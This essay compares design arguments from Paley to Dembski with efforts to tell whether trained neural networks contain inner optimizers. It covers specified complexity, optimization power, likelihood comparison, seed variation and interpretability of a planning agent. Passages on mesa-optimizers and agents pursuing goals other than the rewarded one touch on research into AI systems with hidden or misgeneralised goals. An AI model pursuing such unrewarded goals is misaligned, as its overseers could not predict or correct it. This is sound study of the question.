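# Design inference and the detection of optimization in trained models

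## What a design inference is, and why trained models raise the same question

A design inference is a conclusion, drawn from the features of an object or event, that someone or something produced it on purpose. An archaeologist makes one when she decides that a chipped flint is a tool, and a teacher makes one when he decides from two nearly identical essays that one student copied the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* counts these inferences as largely unproblematic when nature clearly would not produce the object, or when the supposed designer is human or otherwise part of nature. The disputed cases are living things and the universe. For those, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* gives the general form of the argument: the world has some observable feature, the feature is persuasive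 evidence of purpose, and so a designer is the best explanation.

Machine learning researchers now face a question of much the same form. They see a trained neural network do well at a task and ask whether it pursues a goal, or whether it itself searches through possible plans. The older debate is a good place to begin because people have spent two centuries finding out where this kind of reasoning goes wrong.

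### Paley's watch

The best-known design inference is in *Natural Theology* (1802), by the English clergyman William Paley. Paley argued that someone who finds a stone on a heath may suppose it has always lain there, but can't suppose the same of a watch, because "its several parts are framed and put together for a purpose". He concluded that the watch must have had a maker, who understood its construction and designed its use. His inference relied on the fit between the parts and a purpose, and complexity alone would not have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pine needles on a forest floor also lie in a complicated arrangement, and nobody infers that someone arranged them.

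Paley then applied the argument to the eye. Most readers take this as an analogy in which eyes resemble watches, and watches have makers, so eyes probably have one too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had attacked that version a generation earlier, arguing that organisms are not very like machines and that we can observe only one universe, so we can't compare it with others whose origins we know. On the reading preferred in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paley uses the watch to work out a rule that features of this sort cannot come about without a mind, then applies that rule directly to the eye. This makes the argument stronger if the rule holds, but it also means the argument can be refuted by finding another way to produce the features.

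Charles Darwin found that natural selection can fit parts to jobs without anyone aiming at the fit. It keeps some variants and discards others according to their results, and the fit develops over time. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), Darwin recalled that Paley's argument had once seemed conclusive to him, and wrote that it "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". In his example, a door's hinge is still evidence of an intelligent maker, but the hinge of a bivalve shell is not.

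In the same book, Darwin recalls that as a young geologist he attributed the parallel terraces of Glen Roy, in Scotland, to the action of the sea because no other explanation seemed possible at the time. Louis Agassiz then proposed that glacier lakes had made them, and Darwin took this as a lesson "never to trust in science to the principle of exclusion". Any argument for design that works by ruling out the known alternatives likewise risks missing one that nobody has thought of yet.

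### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units. An algorithm sets these weights, rather than a person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the network processes examples, and when it makes mistakes the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers of large language models first do this with billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, then often use reinforcement learning, which gives the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. In each case, training moves the weights in a direction that improves a score.

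A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid and sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right. One policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If the utility function assigns plus one to getting the cheese and minus one to missing it, this policy earns 0.6 on average. A mouse that chooses its direction by tossing a coin follows the uniformly random policy and earns zero on average.

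A process that optimizes need not produce something that optimizes, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as something that searches among options for those that score well on some objective. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of the weights. It selects a model for scoring well, whether or not the model itself searches. Similarly, a person who designs a bottle cap searches through possible shapes for one that keeps the water in, but the finished cap does this without searching. Most image classifiers are like the cap. Training has reduced their error, but they generally label pictures without doing any optimization themselves.

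Some products of optimization are themselves optimizers. Evolution produced humans, who make plans, as well as plants, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as only carrying out heuristics that selection favoured. Training could likewise produce a network that predicts the results of possible plans and picks among them, for which they coined the word mesa-optimizer. An observer can't always identify such a network by its performance. In a game, a network that has memorized good moves and one that plans each move may play identically on every position anyone has tried.

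### Likelihoods, priors and bits

Both debates use a few terms from probability, and an urn example can explain most of them. In *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), a critical review of a book by the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober imagine an urn that someone has filled from one of two buckets. In one bucket 10% of the balls are green, and in the other 1% are. Suppose you draw one ball from the urn and it is green.

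- The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence. Here that is 0.1 for the first bucket and 0.01 for the second.
- The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. If a coin toss chose the bucket, each has a prior of one half.
- The posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the first bucket about 91%.
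- The base rate is the share of cases in a population that have the property in question, before any test. If the bucket came at random from a warehouse where one bucket in a hundred is of the 10% kind, the base rate is 1%.

With that base rate as the prior, the same green ball raises the probability of the 10% bucket to only about 9%. The evidence is ten times more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival, but the hypothesis is still probably false. Fitelson and colleagues therefore insist on separating the likelihood from the posterior. They read Paley's watch as a comparison of likelihoods, in which the watch's features are what one would expect from a watchmaker and very surprising if random physical processes produced them. They treat the prior probability of a watchmaker as a separate question.

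Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, notes that we often know how probable a theory makes an observation but have no idea of the theory's prior probability, and that this is why the philosopher Elliott Sober tests theories against each other. Trained networks raise the same difficulty, because Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that lead training to produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. Without some understanding of those conditions, any prior probability that a network is a mesa-optimizer is close to a guess.

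Bits measure improbability by counting halvings, so an event of probability one half is worth one bit, and an event of probability *p* is worth minus the base-2 logarithm of *p*. A mouse choosing at random would go the right way at ten two-way choices in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average, so that result is worth ten bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add, which makes bits convenient for long sequences of actions. (Some papers use natural logarithms instead. MacDermott and colleagues give a mouse that always finds its cheese a score of 0.69 for a single choice, which equals one bit.) The number of bits always depends on a baseline, the probability distribution used to judge how surprising the result is. If the mouse were in a corridor with the cheese at the only open end, the same walk would be worth zero bits.

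### What corresponds to what

The parts of the two inferences line up as follows.

| Design inference | Paley's watch | Trained model | The mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event | Parts that fit together and work | Behaviour | It moves towards the cheese |
| Chance hypothesis | Random physical processes | Baseline policy | It picks a direction by coin toss |
| Independent pattern | Keeping time | Candidate goal | Plus one for cheese, minus one for none |
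| Designer | The watchmaker | Inner optimizer | A search, in its head, over moves and their results |

The second row is more than an analogy, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure of goal-directedness as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one.

The important word in the third row is "independent". The pattern has to be one you can state without first looking at the result, since otherwise any result will qualify. Hubinger and colleagues again use the bottle cap to make this point, since it perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

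The fourth row is the loosest fit. A watchmaker exists before the watch and is separate from it, whereas an inner optimizer is part of the model and produces the model's behaviour. If a trained network has a maker in Paley's sense, that maker is the training process together with the people who set it up, and nobody doubts that they exist. The question is whether the network itself does any optimizing, which is like asking whether Paley's watch does any designing.

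### Where the two cases differ

We know from the start that an optimizing process produced a trained model. Training leads to performance far above chance on the training task whether or not the network itself searches for anything, so this performance, the most obvious evidence, does little to show whether it searches. Stronger evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as situations that the training never covered.

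We can also repeat the training process, which Hume could not do with his single universe. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small networks that navigate mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and in many cases then trained it to reach a different object. They varied the objects across more than 100 such sequences. Then they put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The training objective did not determine this choice, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. After the second stage, features of the first-stage goal still attracted the agents, so they were not simply heading for whatever resembled their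 latest target. Behaviour can therefore be consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal, and the apparent goal can differ from the one that the latest training rewarded. These choices do not show whether anything inside the agents searches.

However, rerunning the training does not produce the same model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models 45 more times on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the batches of text. Training mostly followed the same course, apart from two outlying runs, but models from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual test questions, at roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that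 models with different seeds diverge during training. Larger models converge again faster, while smaller ones never do. Reruns therefore support claims about a training procedure better than claims about one particular model. They are also expensive for leading systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Finally, we can open the model and intervene on it. An inner optimizer, if there is one, is inside the network, whereas the intentions of Paley's watchmaker were not inside the watch. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent played as if it planned ahead, and it did better with extra computing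 time, but a collection of complicated learned heuristics might have produced the same play. Bush and colleagues decoded from the network's internal activity where the agent was going to push the boxes. When they altered those internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Watching the agent play could not have supplied this evidence. However, it comes from a small network in a simple game, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the inner workings of general-purpose models "remain poorly understood".

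People who agree on all of this still disagree about what justifies the inference, and there are four main views. Dembski holds that we may infer design if an outcome is too improbable under every chance hypothesis and also matches an independent pattern, without asking what a designer would have done. Fitelson and colleagues would compare hypotheses, so that evidence favours design only when design makes it more probable than a stated rival does. Hubinger and colleagues hold that we have to inspect the mechanism, because whether a system optimizes depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap's success at holding water does not make it an optimizer. MacDermott and colleagues, who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treat goals as descriptions that we may apply to a system to the extent that they help us predict its behaviour.

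## Eliminating chance: specified complexity and optimization power

Of the four views, Dembski's requires the least to make an inference, only a chance hypothesis and a pattern. Dembski published the method in *The Design Inference* (1998), the book that Fitelson and colleagues reviewed, and reduced it to one formula in *Specification* (2005). In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how strongly a process optimizes. He wasn't writing about the origin of life, but his measure is almost the same as Dembski's.

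### The explanatory filter

Dembski's 1998 procedure, which he called the explanatory filter, sorts events under three headings: regularity, chance and design. As Fitelson and colleagues reconstruct it, the steps are roughly these:

1. If the event was highly probable, attribute it to a regularity and stop. Nobody needs a designer to explain why a dropped cup fell.
2. If it wasn't, consider chance. Stay with chance unless the event is very improbable on the chance hypothesis and is also "specified", meaning that it fits a pattern of a suitable kind.
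3. If you have rejected both regularity and chance, accept design.

Dembski considers design last because he ranks it as the most complicated of the three explanations. He also defines it as whatever remains once the other two are ruled out. The procedure does not involve calculating how probable the event would be if someone had designed it, and Fitelson and colleagues object to this omission.

"Chance" here can include the results of deliberate action. When a teacher receives two nearly identical essays, Dembski attributes the match to chance if the students worked independently and to design if one copied the other, even though the students wrote both essays on purpose. Presumably independent work counts as chance because nobody aimed at the match. On that reading, the filter can also apply to a trained network, where the chance hypothesis is a policy that ignores the candidate goal.

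### Why improbability is not enough

Any exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. Every set of 100 tosses produces a sequence this improbable, so a tiny probability alone is not enough to reject chance.

Statisticians usually deal with this by naming the pattern before the event. If you announce "all heads" and then toss 100 heads, you have good reason to doubt the coin. Dembski calls such a pattern a prespecification. The rule is safe but too strict, because people sometimes spot a pattern afterwards and are right to take it seriously. His best example is a string of 100 zeros and ones that a friend claims to have got by tossing a coin. Zeros and ones are about equally common, and there is a run of seven zeros, which is normal for real tosses but unusual in sequences people make up. Then you notice that the string lists the binary numbers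 in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on. You would stop believing your friend, even though nobody had named the pattern beforehand.

Unlike an ordinary string, this one has a short description. Gregory Chaitin, Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff developed the mathematics for this in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Few strings can have a short program, because there are few short programs. There are fewer than 2^21 programs of 20 bits or less, so they can produce fewer than 2^21 of the 2^100 possible sequences. The probability that a fair coin produces one of those sequences is therefore below 2^−79, whether or not anyone picked the sequence out in advance.

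Dembski's own test is looser. He uses the simplest description that a particular observer can give in any language she knows, and he calls a pattern a specification if it is easy to describe but unlikely to occur by chance. He illustrates the trade-off with poker. "Royal flush" covers four possible hands, while "four aces and the king of diamonds" covers only one and is therefore a quarter as likely. Dembski still rates the royal flush as the better specification because two words are enough to describe it. The other hand needs a longer description, and an observer could describe a vast number of patterns in that many words and would have been just as impressed by any of them.

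### The formula of 2005

Dembski defines the specified complexity of a pattern T, given a chance hypothesis H, as

−log2 [ M · N · φ(T) · P(T|H) ]

- P(T|H) is the probability that H gives to the pattern. T stands for every outcome that fits the pattern, including the one that occurred.
- φ(T), the Greek letter phi, is the number of patterns that the observer could describe at least as simply as T.
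- M is the number of observers who might have been watching for events of this sort.
- N is the number of opportunities each of them had to see one.

Dembski explains the product with an archer who hits a tiny target T on a large wall. P(T|H) is the probability of hitting T by luck. If the wall has φ(T) targets, none larger than T, the probability of hitting at least one is at most φ(T) · P(T|H), because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. If M archers shoot N arrows each, the probability that at least one arrow hits a target is at most M · N · φ(T) · P(T|H). Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of this product converts it to bits.

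Under Dembski's rule, we may reject chance when specified complexity is greater than 1. A value of 1 corresponds to a product of one half, so above this threshold, chance would more likely than not have produced no match of this kind anywhere in the setting under study. The threshold is low, since chance could still produce a match nearly half the time when the product is just under one half. Dembski prefers a product close to zero.

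Whether chance can plausibly explain an outcome can depend heavily on the number of attempts. William Dembski imagines a prison that releases any inmate who tosses 23 heads in a row. An inmate who tosses a coin every five seconds through an ordinary working week has about an even chance of getting out within ten years. If release required 100 heads in a row, an inmate making ten billion attempts a year would need 10^20 years to have an even chance.

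Dembski uses a fuller example from the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, whose heroes open a Swiss bank deposit box with a ten-digit number made from the Fibonacci sequence. A random guess would succeed once in 10^10 attempts. He assumes 100 customers a day for a century, so M is 3,650,000, and the machine shuts down after one wrong entry, so N is 1. Specified complexity then exceeds 1 if φ is below about 1,400. He thinks an accidental match is implausible if the observer knows no more than about a thousand patterns as simple as the Fibonacci sequence. For a number with no pattern, φ would be around 10^10 and specified complexity about −20.

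The numbers of observers and opportunities are often unknown. In these cases Dembski sets M · N to 10^120, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated as the maximum number of single-bit operations the observable universe could have performed in its history. This lowers the score by about 399 bits. In 1998 Dembski had used a fixed cut-off, treating any specified event with a probability below 10^−150 as too improbable to attribute to chance. He derived that figure by counting the possible changes of state of all elementary particles. He still recommends it as a rule of thumb because φ will seldom exceed 10^30, so 10^120 · φ will seldom exceed 10^150.

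Dembski's main biological case is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria swim with. He describes it as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". He assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 basic concepts, counts this phrase as four of them, and so gets a φ of 10^20. Specified complexity then exceeds 1 only if the probability of the flagellum is below half of 10^−140. Since H is meant to include natural selection, this must be the probability that evolution would produce a flagellum. Dembski wrote that nobody had yet done the precise calculation, though he thought early estimates supported his conclusion.

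The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein, in *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024), objects that the formula is redundant by this stage, because anyone who could show that evolution had so small a probability of producing the flagellum would already have refuted the evolutionary explanation. Winston Ewert, Dembski's frequent co-author, conceded the point in 2014, and their second edition of *The Design Inference* relies instead on a variant called algorithmic specified complexity. Felsenstein's objection does not apply when P(T|H) is easy to calculate, as with coins and bank codes. When it is hard to calculate, the result depends almost entirely on the distribution chosen as H.

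### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, set out instead to define what it means for one process to optimize more strongly than another. His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to weigh what share of the possibilities any group of outcomes makes up. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possibilities that are at least as good as the outcome that occurred. If a process achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so its optimization power is two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition for outcomes that are not equally likely, as minus the logarithm of the probability of doing at least this well by default.

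This is Dembski's formula with the allowances removed. Let the baseline be H, and let T be the set of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. Then optimization power is −log2 P(T|H), and

specified complexity = optimization power − log2 [ M · N · φ(T) ].

The correspondence also works in the other direction, because any pattern defines a crude preference ordering in which outcomes that fit the pattern rank above those that don't. Dembski calls −log2 P(T|H) by itself "absolute specificity". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw the resemblance and joked that it gave intelligent-design advocates a new argument.

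Yudkowsky described the number of bits as how surprised you would be by the result if there were no optimization processes around, and concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for such processes. He set no threshold for rejecting chance outright, and instead used the bits in an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Another commenter pointed out that this calculation also requires the probability of the result if an optimizer were present. If any optimizer in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

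"Optimization process" is also a wider category than "designer". In replies to comments, Yudkowsky treated natural selection as a kind of search, alongside human thought. A well-adapted eye would therefore score highly on his measure, and natural selection would be a good explanation of the score. Dembski includes natural selection in the chance hypothesis, so a high score counts against it. With trained models, what a high score is evidence for also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a network with random weights, a high score may show only that the model was trained.

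One reader complained that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of trials, and the complaint is fair. The mouse that takes ten correct turns in a row scores ten bits. But if a researcher watched 1,024 mice choose at random and reported only the best one, M is 1,024, and correcting for it removes all ten bits. The same correction applies when someone samples a language model a thousand times and publishes the answer that looks most purposeful.

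Yudkowsky also allows for the number of possible goals, though in a different form. If 30 coin flips give an unremarkable string, someone could always claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. His answer is that a description of the mind's goal and power must shorten the description of everything else by more than its own length. Some of the evidence is used to identify the goal, and only the remainder can support the claim that there is an optimizer. This correction serves the same purpose as φ, because if a goal takes *k* bits to write down, roughly 2^*k* goals are at least as short, so log2 φ is about *k*. A researcher who writes down the candidate goal before running the test doesn't need this correction. In Dembski's terms, she has a prespecification, for which φ is 1.

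He also has a counterpart to the regularity step. If a coin always comes up heads, he says, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" is a complete and simpler description. The same rule would apply to a network that gives the same answer to every question, however high that answer ranked.

### Functional information

Biochemists developed a third measure of this form, called functional information. Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 for RNA molecules, and Hazen, Griffin and colleagues extended it to other systems in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They choose a function, measure how well each possible configuration performs it, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction that perform it at least as well as the configuration of interest. Replacing the function with a preference gives optimization power with every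 configuration equally weighted.

One of their examples is a ten-letter message to a fire department about a fire at the corner of Main and Maple Streets. They guess that about 1,000 strings, including FIREONMAIN and some misspellings, would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. There are 26^10 strings of ten letters, so a message that works has about 37 bits of functional information.

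Hazen and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that depends on what a system does, and they used it to study how solutions are distributed among the possibilities. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, they generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions and counted how often each carried out a particular logical operation. Repeated runs showed sharp gaps just above 48 and 58 executions, which may mean that the programs fall into separate families of solutions, each with its own ceiling. For RNA they drew on *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004), which compared eleven structures that bind the molecule GTP. Binding ten times as tightly took about ten more bits, which means that such structures are about a thousand times rarer among random sequences. *On the roles of function and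 selection in evolving systems* (2023) applies the measure to nonliving things such as sand dunes, whose "function" is to persist when disturbed.

None of this was an argument for design. As Felsenstein points out, functional information gives the probability of getting a result in a single random draw, but natural selection is not limited to one draw. He describes a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long with 800 bits of functional information. A random draw has almost no chance of finding it, but a population could reach it by settling on the better letter at 400 sites, one after another, gaining two bits each time. Laboratories do something similar with RNA. They start with up to 10^16 random strands, keep those that stick to a target molecule, copy them with mutations and repeat. After several rounds, the surviving strands bind much better, without anyone having to work out a sequence.

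The engineer and clergyman Kirk Durston nevertheless used functional information to argue for intelligent design, hypothesizing that only minds can produce large amounts of it. Felsenstein's 400-site example directly counters this argument, unless Durston can show that the intermediate steps were useless or unreachable. A trained model's bits may likewise have built up through many small adjustments to its weights.

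### Forty draws out of forty-one

Dembski's favourite example allows an exact calculation. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the county clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew lots to decide which party would have the top line on the ballot, which most people considered an advantage. Republicans sued after the draw of August 1984, saying that the Democrats had come first in 40 of the last 41 draws.

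If each draw was fair and independent, any exact sequence of 41 results has a probability of 1 in 2^41, about 1 in 2.2 trillion, however ordinary it looks. We therefore need the probability of a result at least this favourable to the Democrats. There are 42 such sequences, 41 with a single Republican win and one with none, so the probability is 42/2^41, about 1.9 × 10^−11, or roughly 1 in 52 billion.

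To measure optimization power, we rank the sequences by how many times the Democrats came first. The share of sequences that rank at least as high as the actual result is 42/2^41, so the score is 35.6 bits. Functional information gives the same figure if the "function" is putting Democrats on the top line.

To calculate specified complexity, we start from the same 35.6 bits and subtract log2(M · N · φ). The result is above 1 if M · N · φ is below about 2.6 × 10^10. Dembski says the pattern will pass in most contexts, but his 2005 paper doesn't work out φ for this case, and his other examples suggest two very different methods. For a string of 100 ones, he counts only the strings that are equally simple and gets a φ of 2. With this method, φ for Caputo might be 4: all Democrats, Democrats with at most one exception, and the same two patterns for Republicans. For the flagellum, he counts every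 phrase of the same length in a vocabulary of 100,000 concepts, which would give a two-concept phrase such as "overwhelmingly Democratic" a φ of about 10^10. New Jersey has 21 county clerks who make these draws, so 21 is a reasonable figure for M if we treat each clerk's record as one opportunity.

| M · N | φ | Specified complexity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35.6 | Reject chance |
| 21 | 4 | 29.2 | Reject chance |
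| 1 | 10^10 | 2.4 | Reject chance, narrowly |
| 21 | 10^10 | −2.0 | Keep chance |
| 10^120 | 1 | −363 | Keep chance |

With the universal bound, then, the formula gives no grounds for rejecting chance as the explanation for the draws. The same would be true for any clerk with fewer than 400 draws, even if every draw had gone to the Democrats. Dembski does not intend the bound for cases like this one, where we can estimate the number of clerks and elections. But the example shows how cautious the bound is, and how much the result depends on the number of patterns, which nobody knows how to count precisely.

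The small value of φ is surely right here, because anyone who knew that the clerk was a Democrat and that the top ballot line helped could have named the pattern before the first draw. But that reasoning relies on knowing what a Democratic clerk might want, and Dembski's method was meant to work without that kind of knowledge.

In *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected chance as an explanation for the draws but did not conclude that Caputo had designed the result, whereas in Dembski's filter the conclusion of design follows automatically once chance is rejected. Caputo had been clerk for 24 years, and deputies had made some of the draws. The court put the odds for the whole series at less than 1 in 50 billion and wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance". Yet it found no proof of fraud, let the 1984 draw stand and recommended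 larger capsules and a clearer view for witnesses. A concurring judge added that suspicion fell on the system and not on Caputo. Caputo's side preferred to count only the draws he had made himself since 1968, in which the Democrats had won 14 times out of 14. That is worth 14 bits, so the evidence against a fair draw depends partly on which draws one includes. Writers on design inference often say that the judges caught Caputo cheating. Fitelson and colleagues, for instance, write that he held the job for 41 years, made every draw and lost in court.

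### Inference without a model of the maker

Dembski argues that we can recognize design without knowing anything about the designer. Archaeologists reasonably identify objects as tools even when nobody can guess what they were used for, and he quotes Elliott Sober, one of his main critics, making this point. He also argues that if we had to know what designers are capable of before inferring design, we could never recognize the work of a designer with technology far beyond our own. This seems right as far as it goes, and it matters for any system that may become more capable than the people examining it.

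A third argument is less convincing. An archaeologist recognizes an arrowhead because she has seen others, but she must already have known that people made those on purpose. Even if she watched them being chipped, she had to recognize that the chipping was deliberate. Dembski concludes that this recognition must come from patterns alone. But each of us knows from our own experience what it is like to design something, and we can use that experience as a starting point for recognizing design by others.

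The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that we may have overlooked an explanation. Dembski replies that an unknown chance hypothesis doesn't count against a design inference until someone produces evidence for it, and that scientists routinely argue by eliminating alternatives. Darwin's mistake about the terraces of Glen Roy shows the risk. He concluded that the sea had formed them when nobody had yet proposed the true explanation, a glacial lake. The risk depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives. Only a limited number of processes could make capsules drawn from a box favour one party 40 times in 41. For trained networks, the search for alternatives has barely begun, and a large stock of learned heuristics is always a possible explanation.

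Both versions remain useful because they need only outcomes, a ranking or pattern, and a baseline. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is most useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict that it will end up in a narrow range of outcomes. For example, a spectator who can't predict any of a strong chess program's moves can still expect it to win. When an evaluator can query a model but not inspect its internals, outcomes may be the only evidence available.

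Wildstein, one of the Republicans who sued Caputo, had evidence of this sort. In *Ballot Draw Day* (2026), he recalls standing on the other side of the glass in 1984 and watching Caputo pull out a slip marked "Democrat". He suspected that Caputo had frozen one of the capsules or marked it with a fingernail. When a deputy later took over the draws, the Democrats won those too. Wildstein writes, "I still don't know how he did it," but he had good reason to reject the hypothesis of a fair draw.

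## Comparing hypotheses: what design or a goal would lead us to expect

Wildstein could dismiss the fair draw easily because he had another explanation to hand, a Democratic clerk who wanted Democrats at the top of the ballot. Fitelson and colleagues think all evidence for design works like this. In their view an observation never counts for design, or against chance, on its own. It can only favour one hypothesis over another:

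evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if and only if P(E|H1) > P(E|H2)

Evidence favours a hypothesis H1 over a rival H2 if the evidence is more probable under H1 than under H2. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the evidence favours H1. Anyone who uses the rule to infer design or a goal has to say what that design or goal would lead us to expect.

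### Improbable results and true theories

If a theory rules an event out and the event happens, the theory is false. But Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that we can't conclude a theory is probably false just because something happened that it made very improbable. Any long sequence of fair coin tosses is a counterexample, since the theory that the coin is fair is correct but gave that exact sequence a tiny probability.

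Dembski accepts this much, which is why he also asks for a pattern. But Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall in which an improbable result supports the hypothesis that made it improbable. A valet fetches one of your two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. You draw a white ball. The chance of drawing one from the 2% urn is only one in 50, but that is 20,000 times the chance of drawing one from the other urn, so the result is strong evidence that the valet brought the 2% urn.

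Fitelson and colleagues make the same point with their urn of 10% or 1% green balls. This time you draw ten balls, of which seven are green. If each draw leaves the proportions about the same, the probabilities are:

- 10% urn: 120 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^3, or about 1 in 114,000
- 1% urn: 120 × 0.01^7 × 0.99^3, or about 1 in 860 billion

The 120 is the number of orders in which seven green balls and three others can appear. It cancels when we divide one line by the other, leaving 10^7 × (0.9/0.99)^3, so the draw is about 7.5 million times more likely from the 10% urn than from the other. Even if only one urn in a hundred were of the 10% kind, the odds would still be about 76,000 to one that the balls came from a 10% urn.

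Dembski argued in 1998 that we fall into a "probabilistic inconsistency" if we believe a chance hypothesis that predicts against an event and then see the event happen. Both urn hypotheses predicted against seven green balls. If that were a reason to reject one, it would be a reason to reject both, although we know that one of them is true. The result's improbability is about 17 bits under the 10% urn hypothesis and about 40 bits under the 1% urn hypothesis. Only the difference, about 23 bits, matters for choosing between them.

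### Lotteries, comets and mixed causes

One of Fitelson and colleagues' objections to the explanatory filter concerns a lottery with 10,000 tickets, in which Jones buys one ticket and wins. Dembski's 1998 threshold depends on how many events of the same kind ever occur, and under it we reject chance when the probability of at least one such win is below one half. If this is the only lottery in the history of the universe, that probability is 1 in 10,000. Provided the filter's other conditions hold, we would have to conclude that someone rigged the draw merely because somebody won.

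Now suppose there have been many lotteries. After about 7,000, the probability that some named holder of a single ticket wins somewhere rises above one half. Under the filter, we then keep chance as the explanation, even if we have good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin fixed the result. We reach the wrong answer in both versions because we considered only how well chance explains the win, without comparing it with rigging.

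Dembski's 2005 formula softens the first result. Naming Jones takes no more words than naming any other ticket-holder, so φ would be about 10,000. This cancels the 1 in 10,000 probability and leaves a specified complexity of zero. The second result is harder to avoid, since lotteries elsewhere still lower the score of a draw the cousin ran.

Fitelson and colleagues also object that the filter covers whole categories of hypotheses. Dembski wants to reject every chance hypothesis together, and he wrote that before using the filter "we need to know what probability distribution(s), if any, were operating". Hardly anyone knows this. Paley didn't have a complete list of the mindless processes that could produce a watch. He compared one such process with one kind of maker, and reasonably preferred the maker. The filter would therefore have ruled out the most famous inference to design, although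 Dembski built it to support such inferences. The same requirement would be hopeless for a neural network, because nobody can list every goalless rule that it might have learned. A comparison requires only one rival, but it supports only the modest conclusion that a goal explains the behaviour better than that rival does.

In the first step of his filter, Dembski tests for regularity by asking whether the event is common, without asking what any particular law predicts. Newton's mechanics precisely predicts the return of a comet, but the return is rare, so someone who followed the procedure literally would reject regularity as the explanation.

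The filter has no place for mixed causes. If each of forty ballot draws has a probability of one half, the filter has us attribute each draw to chance, but the whole series is improbable enough that we attribute it to design. And if chance explains one event and design explains another, the filter cannot simply combine the two explanations to explain the pair. This matters for trained models, whose behaviour may well combine a goal with habits and errors. Someone comparing likelihoods can state a mixed hypothesis, such as "heads for the cheese four times in five and otherwise moves at random", and work out what it predicts.

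### What would the designer have wanted?

Comparing likelihoods requires a probability for the evidence under design, and Sober thinks the biological argument can't supply one. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no competent designer would have given pandas their clumsy "thumb", a spur of bone they use to strip bamboo. Creationists replied that Gould couldn't know what a designer would have wanted for pandas. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, Sober (2007) accepts this reply, but it applies equally to the creationists' own argument. If we know nothing about what the designer wanted, we can't say we should expect a well-made eye from one either.

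Most theories predict nothing without further assumptions. The laws of optics, for example, do not predict an eclipse without the positions of the earth, moon and sun. Sober requires independent evidence for these assumptions, meaning that our reasons for accepting them must not depend on the theory being tested or on the observation used to test it. Astronomers can meet this condition because they have other ways of finding the moon's position, but nobody has independent evidence about the aims and abilities of an unknown designer of eyes.

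We could postulate a designer who wanted the eye to have exactly the features we find and was able to produce them. Those features would then have a probability of one under design. But an evolutionist could also get a probability of one by saying that natural selection gave the eye exactly those features. Sober therefore wants hypotheses that don't have the observations built into them.

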